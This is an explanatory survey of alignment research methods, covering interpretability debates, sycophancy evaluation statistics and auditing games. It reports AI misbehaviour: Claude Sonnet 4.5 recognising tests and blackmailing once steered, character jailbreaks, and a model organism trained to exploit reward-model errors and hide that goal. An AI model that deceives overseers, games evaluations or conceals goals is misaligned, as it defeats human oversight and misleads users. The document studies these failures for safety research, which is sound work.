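Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, and thinks the same of bad concrete problems. He says he never called for metrics in general and is defending one in particular, which he reached after several technical advances in auditing. He also denies that measurement is at odds with insight. He argues that solving a problem nobody else can is a great way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought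 possible.

Marks is happy for researchers to construct such a problem after they have the insight, though he prefers to have one in advance because it can guide other people's work. His example fits the first case better, since the scientists who discovered nuclear fission were not trying to build a bomb.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than Ngo's opening comment suggests. Marks points out that Ngo's argument would count against any concrete problem set in advance, with or without a metric. They disagree about whether anyone in alignment knows enough yet to set a good problem. Marks thinks he does, for auditing, and asks critics to say what is wrong with his specific metric, whereas Ngo's reasons for doubt are general. They also view the field's confusion differently. Marks accepts that confusion may be normal in a young field, but says he would still welcome an advance that made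 it easier to see which research directions are working.

Two other commenters addressed the metric itself. Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but worries that the test models will differ so much from the misalignment that concerns him most that improving scores on them won't be very useful. Fabien Roger expects most techniques to score near 0% or 100% on any given test model, so he cares much less about a tool that raises an auditor's success from 50% to 60% than about one that obviously helps a lot. Marks takes intermediate scores more seriously, but isn't sure this disagreement matters. These objections seem more useful than the examples from the history of science, because researchers can check them by building test models and running the tools.

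### Exploring with a time limit

Google DeepMind's team takes a middle position. It thinks that curiosity is a powerful source of insights, but that researchers easily get absorbed in questions that are interesting but unimportant. So it lets them explore without a target for a while, under some constraints.

Researchers should start in a setting that looks valuable for several reasons, so that the project does not depend on one theory of how AI goes wrong. Examples include models that reason at length, deception by models in real use, and whether models have goals. The team excludes toy models, very small language models and models deliberately given a flaw, because researchers could spend months on quirks that exist nowhere else. Projects on these can still be good, but they need a more convincing underlying goal and proxy task. Newer settings are better because fewer people have studied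 them.

The researchers also set a time limit before they begin. They aim for two weeks, which they admit is aggressive, and allow longer when experiments are slow. Every few days they stop and ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that would validate their findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. They may tailor the task to the findings, but it can't rely purely on the method's own concepts. If they find no task, they should drop the project or allow themselves one extension, also with a time limit.

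When answering objections, the team softens this rule by describing the limit as a check-in. People may continue afterwards if they still have ideas or see progress, provided they deliberately decide to. They can also try a different approach to the same problem every two weeks. This version is easier to defend against arguments like Ngo's but also easier to abuse, because a researcher who is enjoying a project can nearly always see signs of progress.

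Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project shows how a target can emerge from exploration. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of the reasoning model's writing. Most of the large differences fell at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was mainly bad at telling when to do it.

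They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model did the writing and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. At each signal, a steering vector pushed the base model to do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They probably could not have chosen this test on the first day, because it only makes sense to someone who already suspects that timing is the difficulty.

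The team often recommends that less experienced researchers compromise by picking a tentative proxy task, working on it for a few days and then reconsidering. It did this itself with a large collection of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. Its tentative tasks included finding strange behaviour and looking for signs of evaluation awareness. The researchers found some of both, including a frustrated model that wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". They report that the work was much less productive before they had a goal.

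### Leaving the objective task until last

Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic explores more freely. Google DeepMind's researchers say the team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries anything that might explain it until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

One of the team's best-known results began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking it was in real use. The model had scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Steering raised the rate to roughly 8%.

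The blackmail rate would have been a bad target, because a researcher could raise it by making the model worse. Suppressing evaluation awareness was a safer target, but it wasn't enough, because many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail. The Google DeepMind team therefore had to keep exploring. Exploring has its own risk, because people who try many vectors may settle on one that adds misalignment instead of revealing it. The team considered this possibility and doubts that it explains the result.

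The "assistant" project shows the approach from beginning to end. Christina Lu led it, starting from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", where "the Assistant" means the helpful character a chatbot plays by default. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters, such as a jester, an oracle or a consultant, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. For each character, they averaged a model's activations over the answers in which it had taken on the role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction ran from ghosts and bards at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and each model's default character was almost at the consultants' end. The characters'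 positions along this direction were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

So far this was an intriguing pattern with no proven use. The objective tasks came afterwards. Some jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would willingly help with something harmful, and these succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much rarer. The researchers then designed a gentler intervention, *activation capping*, which replaces an activation h with

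h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it, and τ is a minimum. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula raises it to τ and changes nothing else about h. Otherwise h stays the same. In the two models tested, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

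The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using results from these same evaluations, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller. Even so, the result would matter to someone with no interest in the geometry of characters. The Google DeepMind team thinks the project might have made no progress if it had begun with proxy tasks. This is plausible because a researcher who only wanted to stop jailbreaks would have had little reason to ask a model to play a ghost.

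Google DeepMind's researchers think Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax their limits. The team is often among the first to examine the internals of a new frontier model, and it can read private data such as training transcripts. So much of this material is unexplored that an open-ended search will probably find something, which makes it less important to abandon bad ideas quickly. The team also has unusually good judgement about which leads to pursue, and most researchers have neither that judgement nor that access.

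Early access explains the Sonnet 4.5 result better than it explains the assistant project, because Lu and colleagues studied versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama that anyone can download. Their advantages were judgement and time. A strict two-week limit might well have ended the project before anyone noticed the axis.

### Does the score crowd out understanding?

Some critics fear that even a late test has too much influence over what people study. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about a model and one for improving a chosen metric. Google DeepMind's approach is supposed to keep both. But researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with simple methods that avoid that extra work. Yogesh expects that the projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, and that eventually nobody will ask separately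 whether anyone learned anything from them.

His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable text. Their developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method fails as an explanation and might also fail as a safety monitor. His warning about the method is fair, but it doesn't show that a metric displaced better work. That would require knowing which projects people dropped and why.

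Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more precise about what a good score can fail to show. A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request shows only a correlation. If researchers change the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. The paper treats causal analysis as a complement to proxy tasks, a way to say when success on them should carry over, which matters a good deal when the goal concerns models that nobody has built.

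Understanding may also be easier to score than Yogesh implies. Leo Gao of OpenAI still hopes to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that exploration is disproportionately good at producing breakthroughs, but that a field needs feedback. One of his measures applies to *circuits*, the parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour. Researchers disable everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier work studied an existing one.

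Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones, which could lead them to repeat the mistake made with SAEs. Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it would any other work.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research with no practical purpose. Bau's example is Galileo, who impressed the Venetian senate by using his telescope to spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky for no practical purpose. A reader named Davi objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long thought about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the sky would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised Galileo looks rather like one of Google DeepMind's explorers, who chooses a promising place to look without knowing what is there.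 Unlike the DeepMind team, Bau still thinks a question such as what it means to think is worth pursuing even if the answer has no use.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Nobody in this debate has compared the two approaches systematically. The evidence is mostly successes, such as Darwin's work and the Assistant axis, with no count of the explorations that found nothing. Google DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs. They claim only that interpretability already has too much, because many researchers enjoy that kind of work most.

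Fixing the target first makes sense when a researcher can already describe the failure and produce it in a current model, as Casademunt and Juang could. It also makes sense when the contribution is a new method, because the researcher needs a task on which to show that the method beats simpler ones. A target meant for a whole field, like Marks's, needs more scrutiny than one for a single project, since its faults will affect the work of everyone who adopts it.

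Exploration makes more sense when a behaviour is new and poorly explained, especially if experiments are quick and someone on the project has a record of spotting promising leads. If the contribution is an explanation, the test can wait until there is something to explain. How long it can wait depends partly on when the researchers expect dangerous systems to arrive. Google DeepMind's team takes the possibility of arrival within two to five years seriously enough that it particularly values work that would be useful by then, while someone confident of having decades can explore for longer. A newcomer using a well-studied technique on a tiny model has the weakest case for starting without a target.

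## Checking whether an idea can be scored before investing in it

A target can turn out to be useless whether a researcher picked it on the first day or after two months of exploring. The test may have too few questions to detect the improvement, or people may disagree about which answers are bad. A researcher who looks for such problems can find most of them within hours or days, and checking before building the method can avoid a lot of wasted work.

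In a made-up example, a researcher proposes a change to a model's training that should make it less sycophantic. The model now gives sycophantic answers to 30% of test questions, and she expects 25% after the change. Her proposal could fail at almost every step below, even though the result looks easy to measure. Tests of sycophancy already exist, and a judge model can grade thousands of answers overnight. The problem therefore seems to be *outcome-gradable*. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses this term for research with results that a program can score, whatever method produced them.

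### Deciding what would count as failure

George Heilmeier once ran DARPA, the US military's research agency, and wrote eight questions to answer about a proposed project. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists them. Most are about aims, costs and risks, but the last is about the "mid-term and final 'exams'" that will check for success.

Before running an experiment, the researcher should write down the result that would make her drop the idea, such as a fall of less than 2 points in the measured rate on 1,000 questions, though she does not know yet whether 1,000 is enough. This takes ten minutes. If no result would make her drop the idea, she should stop, because she can't learn anything from the experiment. For example, she might take a lower rate as proof that the method works but blame an unchanged rate on the model being too small.

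Writing down the reasoning behind an idea early also makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. Each agent had to describe its method and why it should work before training began, and the system froze that text before anyone saw a result. The descriptions did not include a predicted score, which a researcher using this approach should probably add.

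### Finding out where the right answers come from

Scoring sycophancy requires a way to tell which answers are sycophantic. If a user insists on a false date for a battle, researchers can check the date in a reference book, but they need human judgement to assess feedback on a user's poem. A third option is to measure how much the answer changes with the user's opinion, as the Pander Score does. This works even if nobody knows the correct answer. In other areas of safety research, experimenters may have to plant a flaw in a model to have anything to check against.

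The quickest test is to read a sample of the questions and responses. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's responses for every benchmark they considered. They rejected a benchmark if they found wrong labels, or if the model seemed to have misunderstood the test instead of showing the behaviour being tested. Reading 25 items takes an hour or two and reliably catches only large problems. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one is 93%, but if 2% are wrong, it is only 40%.

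It also helps to give the grader some answers whose quality is already known. People who design scored research tasks for AI agents do this routinely. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent proposes tasks and must supply a solution to each, which the researchers run through the real grader before admitting the task. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires a reference solution that reliably reaches the target score within the time allowed, as well as review by at least two experts who did not write the task. For the sycophancy proposal, the researcher could write ten sycophantic answers and ten honest ones by hand and see whether the judge model can tell them apart.

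A researcher should not invest in an idea if she picks one of its test questions at random and cannot say how anyone would establish the correct answer, even with unlimited time. Many questions about a model's hidden knowledge have this problem.

### Getting two graders to agree

Two people can grade the same 50 answers separately in half a day. In a pilot of similar size reported in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 conversations, and each pair agreed on the final verdict 86.1% of the time on average.

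Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. If two graders each call 5% of answers sycophantic at random, they will still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle more than two graders. In the 48-conversation pilot, alpha was 0.67 for the final verdict but only 0.46 for the seemingly simpler question of whether the user had given the model a cue to agree with. Kappa can also be misleading when a label is rare. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, kappa was sometimes zero or negative even though the human and the judge model agreed on most cases. A pilot should therefore include plenty of examples of both answers, and the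 researcher should look at both kappa and the raw agreement rate.

People often disagree about sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that its five authors labelled 300 responses, three authors per response, and agreed with one another 75.2% of the time on average. The judge model matched the majority label 81.5% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports 72.9% agreement between humans and 79.0% between the model and a human on yes-or-no questions about what a conversation contained. Humans who are right 84% of the time and a model that is right 93% of the time would produce almost exactly these last two figures if their errors were independent.

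Two judge models can agree because they make the same mistake, so at least one of the graders in a pilot should be a person. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a test in which two judge models disagreed about 530 tutoring answers, and the authors ruled 520 of them sycophantic. The authors also checked 100 answers on which the models had agreed, and found 10 sycophantic ones that both had passed.

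A judge model can match the human consensus even when the humans differ a good deal among themselves. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between a judge model and the consensus of five people using a five-point scale, but much lower agreement among the five. This is weak evidence, because the raters were Keough and people close to him. The disagreement among the raters also complicates his argument that pass-or-fail verdicts throw away most of the information. In his data, the judge model's verdict on whether the model had refused explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. A five-point scale may contain more information, but researchers can't use it until people can agree on the points.

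If two careful people still agree little more often than chance after one rewrite of the instructions, the project should stop or change its measure. Adding more questions averages out careless mistakes, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement over what sycophancy is.

### Measuring the room for improvement

A score of 75% means little without knowing where the model started and how high it could go. The *gap-closed score* takes both into account:

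gap closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible − baseline).

The fraction of the gap closed between the baseline and the best possible result is 0 for no improvement and 1 for the best possible result. For example, a researcher might measure the percentage of answers that are not sycophantic. If her baseline is 70%, the best possible result is 100% and she hopes for 75%, her idea would close 5/30 of the gap, or about 0.17.

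This score makes different tests comparable, but a small gap magnifies noise. An error of 1 percentage point changes the score by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points. With the 4-point gap, one method could easily seem to close a quarter of the gap and another three quarters, even if the two are equally good.

The baseline should be the best simple method, for the same reason that Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries rewording the prompt first. Keough scored models for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5, and they averaged 2.21 with no special instructions. A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average to 1.16. By the formula, that closed 87% of the gap, leaving 0.16 of a point for a more sophisticated method to remove. A Gemini model graded other Gemini models, so the exact figures are open to doubt. Still, anyone proposing to retrain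 a model should first spend an afternoon trying instructions like this. Training might be worthwhile if, for example, it holds up better in long conversations, but then the test should include long conversations.

The top of the scale also needs checking, because it may be out of reach. If a grader wrongly flags 10% of honest answers as sycophantic, a perfect model will score 10% sycophancy. Xu and colleagues have a person write a good solution and use its score as a fixed point, so they don't have to guess the highest achievable score. On tasks where a program might become a hundred times faster, they use a logarithmic scale and give the human solution a score of 0.5, which leaves room for an agent to beat it.

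Chen and colleagues decided in advance to pair a failure with a model only if the model's starting score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A model above 0.9 had too little left to gain, and one below 0.05 might lack some ability that the test requires and that a safety method could not be expected to supply. Among the models that qualified, they chose the one with the most room to improve. A researcher whose gap is no bigger than her measurement error should likewise choose a model with more room to improve, or give up on that test.

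### Comparing the expected effect with the noise

This check needs only a calculator, and it rules out a surprising number of experiments. Suppose the researcher tests the old and new models on 200 questions each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of all those she might have asked. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is then √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n questions. For the difference between two separately measured rates it is

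√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.045.

That is 4.5 percentage points, and she hopes to see a difference of 5. Even if the training works as well as she expects, she has only about a 20% chance of a statistically significant result.

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) and a 5% chance of declaring one that does not exist. These correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of questions per model:

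n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The expected effect is squared in the denominator, so detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many questions. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues selected had around 200 test examples on average, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between separately tested models. Their minimum was 25 examples, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 10 points. Tests this small can identify a method that removes most of a failure, but they can't reliably detect a modest gain like the one in this proposal.

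#### Using the same questions for both models

The calculation above assumes that the two models answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, the researcher can compare them question by question, and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. For example, a question that leads nearly every model to flatter the user no longer adds noise by appearing in only one model's sample.

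Now only the questions where the verdict changes matter. Let b be the share of questions where the new training fixes a sycophantic answer, and c the share where it creates one. The effect is b − c, and the variance per question is b + c − (b − c)². If the training fixes 8% of the answers and makes 3% sycophantic, the effect is still 5 points, but the variance is 0.1075 instead of 0.3975, so about 340 questions would be enough.

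She will not know b and c before the experiment. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance for a single model. That is about half the variance from two separate samples, so she needs roughly 625 questions instead of 1,250. Wang's main examples are tests of coding and mathematics, so the rule is only a starting point for sycophancy. She could check how often verdicts change by comparing two models she already has.

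Asking each question several times reduces noise further, because a model may give a different answer each time. Wang finds that when two models are compared, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was typically 11 points with separate samples and 8 with paired ones. It fell to between 2 and 4 points when Wang also averaged over repeated answers.

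Miller advises against making a model's answers repeatable by setting its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Doing so changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the differences between questions, since a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one it always gets right.

#### Counting questions that are not independent

A sycophancy test might contain 1,250 prompts built from 50 facts, with 25 phrasings of each. If the model tends to give way on some facts and hold firm on others, those prompts provide little more information than 50 questions would. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that treated all the questions as independent. Chen and colleagues took the cautious approach of counting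 underlying scenarios toward their minimum of 25.

#### Training the same model twice

All of this describes the noise in testing one trained model. But the proposal is about a way of training, and two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models because the starting values and the order of the data are partly random. Error bars calculated from the test questions do not include this variation between runs.

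Suppose that repeated runs typically differ from their average by 2 points. The standard error of a comparison between one old run and one new run is then at least 2.8 points, so a 5-point difference won't be significant however many questions the test has. The researcher would need at least three runs of each recipe. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the variation caused by different starting values and data orders closely tracks how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of a single run. She can therefore estimate that variation with less compute by scoring the last few versions of a model she has already trained.

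If she needs more questions or runs than she can manage, she can look for a larger effect by using a more sycophantic model or questions that provoke more flattery. If neither is possible, she should stop, because she probably won't detect an effect even if she is right.

### Allowing for a grader that makes mistakes

Now suppose that the judge model is wrong about 10% of the answers of each kind. It misses a tenth of the sycophantic answers and flags a tenth of the honest ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If the true rate is θ, the judge catches a share q₁ of the sycophantic answers and correctly passes a share q₀ of the honest ones, then the rate it reports is

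q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

With both shares at 0.9, a true rate of 30% appears as 34% and a true rate of 25% appears as 30%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4. The number of questions needed per model rises from 1,250 to about 2,130, or perhaps half that if both models answer the same ones.

Two graders who each make independent mistakes 10% of the time agree on 82% of answers. Human pairs agreed less often than that in two of the three studies above, so an error rate of 10% is not pessimistic.

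Lee and colleagues show how to correct the reported rates. The researcher has people label a sample of answers, estimates q₁ and q₀ from the labels and solves the formula for θ. This removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision, because the correction increases the noise by the same factor as the difference. It also requires a fair amount of labelling. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, it took about 200 human labels to get an uncertainty interval less than 10 points wide for a single rate.

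The problem is more serious when the judge has different error rates on the two models. Suppose the new training makes the model more polite when it disagrees, and the judge therefore mislabels 20% of its honest answers as flattery, up from 10%. The true rate has fallen to 25%, but the judge's labels give a rate of 37.5%, compared with 34% for the old model. The researcher would wrongly conclude that her method had increased flattery.

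Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem in real data. A judge's quality can be summarised as q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge model scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same estimate of the judge's errors, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Checking the judge separately on each model's answers avoids this problem. The new model does not exist at the screening stage, but the old model, instructed to disagree politely, is a reasonable stand-in. If the judge's error rates on the two differ by about as much as the effect the researcher expects, she needs a better judge before she goes on.

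### Working out what one measurement costs

The researcher should time one measurement, from changing the method to reading the score, and multiply that time by the number of attempts she is likely to need. If each attempt takes a week, she will get about a dozen in three months, and coding mistakes will spoil some of them.

Quick measurements are valuable because few methods work the first time. Xu and colleagues gave 17 AI models 36 engineering and research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The models that did best kept measuring and revising, which mattered more than the quality of their first attempt. This evidence comes from AI agents, but there is little reason to think people are different.

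Chen and colleagues limited each training run to about 30 minutes on one processor and the evaluation to about another 30. When a benchmark took longer, they used a representative part of it or replaced a slow grader after checking that the substitute reproduced the original verdicts. They point out that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, and a half-hour test will miss those. If the whole budget covers only one or two measurements of the actual target, and nobody has a cheaper measurement that tracks it, the project can't use the score to guide its work and can at best use it to evaluate the finished result.

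### Trying to raise the score dishonestly

A model that contradicts everybody would score very well on a test in which the user is always wrong. If the grader only looks for agreement, a model that answers every question by listing considerations on both sides would also score very well. The researcher can check for these problems in an hour by instructing a model to behave in each of these ways and scoring it. If the model beats her expected 25% either way, the test rewards something other than resistance to flattery.

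The repair is often simple. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a human researcher proposed a method for reducing deception that included training examples in which pressure pushed the model towards the truth. Making the user right on half the questions in a sycophancy test does the same, because a model that always disagrees with the user then fails half the test. Xu and colleagues go further and instruct an AI agent to look for shortcuts in every new task. They repair or remove any task that the agent can solve without a genuine improvement.

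A method can also raise the score while damaging something the test doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues checked for this by rejecting methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Their instruction-following check used 200 prompts and counted a drop as damage only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell for the winning method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and all of those methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that nothing has changed. A test for side effects needs a sample size calculation just as the main test does, but people seem to forget this more easily.

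If the only way to block a cheat is to have a person read every answer and decide whether it was really honest, the automatic score has failed. The person's judgement may still be useful, but it will be far slower than automatic scoring.

### Finding a second setting

An improvement on one test may depend on the wording of its questions. Before starting, the researcher should find a second test for checking the result, and not use that test while developing the method.

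Chen and colleagues set two conditions for this second test. It must involve the same mechanism, because lying under pressure and lying when told to may need different remedies. It must also come from a different source, such as a new subject or a new kind of task. For sycophancy, their agents worked on tests in which a user states a belief, asks for feedback or describes a personal conflict. The held-out test was the part of SYCON Bench in which the user's question contains a false assumption.

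Relying on a single test can be a mistake. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the results did not carry over. Wen and colleagues were similarly disappointed when they applied a method that had worked on small models to a production system, and the half-point gain was within the noise.

Finding a suitable second test takes a few hours of reading. If there isn't one, a researcher who is content to make a claim about one test can still go ahead, but one who wants to claim that a model has become less sycophantic in general should not.

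### Doing first what could end the project soonest

The best task to start with is the one most likely to end the project per hour of effort. Writing the code that runs the test is certain to work, but that effort is wasted if the graders turn out to disagree. The hardest task is not necessarily the right place to start either, since it may take weeks and still be likely to succeed.

A rough formula helps compare the checks. If a check takes t hours and has probability p of finding a problem that ends the project, and that problem could turn up at any moment during the check, the hourly rate of finding it is −ln(1 − p)/t. Here are some guesses for the sycophancy proposal.

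| Check | Hours | Chance of ending the project | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate how many questions are necessary | 0.5 | 30% | 0.71 |
| Try a short instruction as the baseline | 3 | 40% | 0.17 |
| Read 25 questions and 25 answers | 2 | 25% | 0.14 |
| Have two people grade 50 answers | 6 | 30% | 0.06 |
| Train the old model again with a new random seed | 20 | 25% | 0.01 |

The probabilities are guesses, and it doesn't matter whether the second or third check comes first. But the calculation is worth doing before the training run even if the guesses are wrong by a factor of ten. The five checks take about 32 hours in total, and there is a good chance that one of the first three will make the rest unnecessary.

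Sometimes the researcher can test the idea itself by faking its most difficult part. Suppose her training method depends on a classifier that recognises when a user is mistaken, and building a good one might take a month. She could first label a few hundred questions by hand and train with those. If the model is just as sycophantic with perfect labels, an imperfect classifier is unlikely to help. If it becomes much less sycophantic, she has learned how much the classifier could help.

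### Three verdicts

After these checks, a proposal should get one of three verdicts.

The sycophancy proposal can be **scored now** if the researcher has around 1,100 reasonably independent questions that both models can answer, a judge that makes similar mistakes on both models' answers, and enough computing time for several training runs. A short instruction to the model must also not already remove all the sycophancy. If these conditions hold, she can run the experiment and trust the result, even if it is disappointing.

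**Building the missing measure first.** A researcher with only 200 questions can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 9 points, even with a paired comparison. The right answers exist and people can agree on them, so the obstacle is a lack of questions. Building the measure first also makes sense when someone has just noticed a failure in a handful of transcripts. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few such examples into a realistic test that the model would find hard to recognise as a test. This work deserves its own schedule and its own tests, because a researcher who treats it as a preliminary chore is likely to cut it short and end up with a score she doesn't trust.

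**Some ideas can't be scored yet.** For some questions, nobody can get the right answer in time. Bowkis and colleagues describe the final product of alignment research as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. A developer needs this estimate to be accurate as well as reassuring. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days, but a developer releases too few models to check its estimates this way. Researchers can score individual pieces of evidence, but they still have to judge how much each piece should count towards the estimate, as experts do when they rate research proposals.

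Very rare failures can also be impossible to score. A behaviour that occurs once in every 1,000 conversations may not appear in a test of 3,000, yet a system with millions of users would produce it constantly. A test of that size would be too small to show that a method had halved the rate.

This last verdict can change if a more capable model shows the behaviour often enough to measure, or if someone finds a way to provoke it. The researcher should write down which development would change her mind, so that she knows when to run the checks again.

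## Creating known answers where the world supplies none

Some ideas fail these checks only because researchers lack *ground truth*, the correct answers against which to check their results. Researchers can sometimes create it. They can plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it, or pick a task whose answers experts know and hide those answers from whoever supervises the model. A developer can also wait until people are using a model, then check the results of its earlier tests against the problems those people run into.

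### A goal that four teams had to find

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and fruit flies. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a model with a hidden goal. Four teams had to work out what was wrong with the model.

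The planted goal was to exploit the errors of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model overrates some habit, a language model can earn a higher score by adopting it, whether or not users like it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained a model to have this goal.

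The team first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes, reminders to vote and needless decimal places. It then trained the model to act on most of these biases but held a few out. The model exploited the held-out biases too, although it had only read about them, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, the team trained it to keep the goal secret when questioned.

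Three of the four teams found the goal. They could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the training data. That is plausible, given how much some of the documents revealed. But the fourth team lacked the model's internals as well as the data, so the comparison can't show which it needed more.

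### Playing the game again

Nobody could settle that question by rerunning the game with the same people, because they now knew the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit fresh teams for every tool that someone wants to test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved this in 2025 by replacing the people with AI agents. An agent can start from exactly the same state hundreds of times, so researchers can give it a tool in some runs, leave the tool out of others, and calculate

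value of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

The investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine that found training documents by meaning mattered most.

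Anthropic built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result.

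The 13% and 42% are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had only one good test model and used it both to develop the investigator and to evaluate it. Marks points out that this is a particular danger in auditing, where nearly all the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. Once an auditor suspects that a model sabotages the training of its successor, for example, confirming it is fairly easy. A researcher who knows the answer can therefore accidentally reveal it in the investigator's instructions.

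### Counting what an audit misses

The seven out of ten is a kind of number that researchers can rarely get from an ordinary model. Two quantities describe how well an audit did:

precision = real problems reported / all problems reported

recall = real problems reported / all problems present.

Suppose auditors report eight problems in an ordinary model and six turn out to be real. Their precision is 75%, but their recall could be six out of seven or six out of sixty, because nobody knows how many problems the model has. If the experimenters planted ten problems, they can calculate recall as the fraction of those ten that the auditors find. Developers most need to know recall before releasing a model, because the problems an audit misses will reach users.

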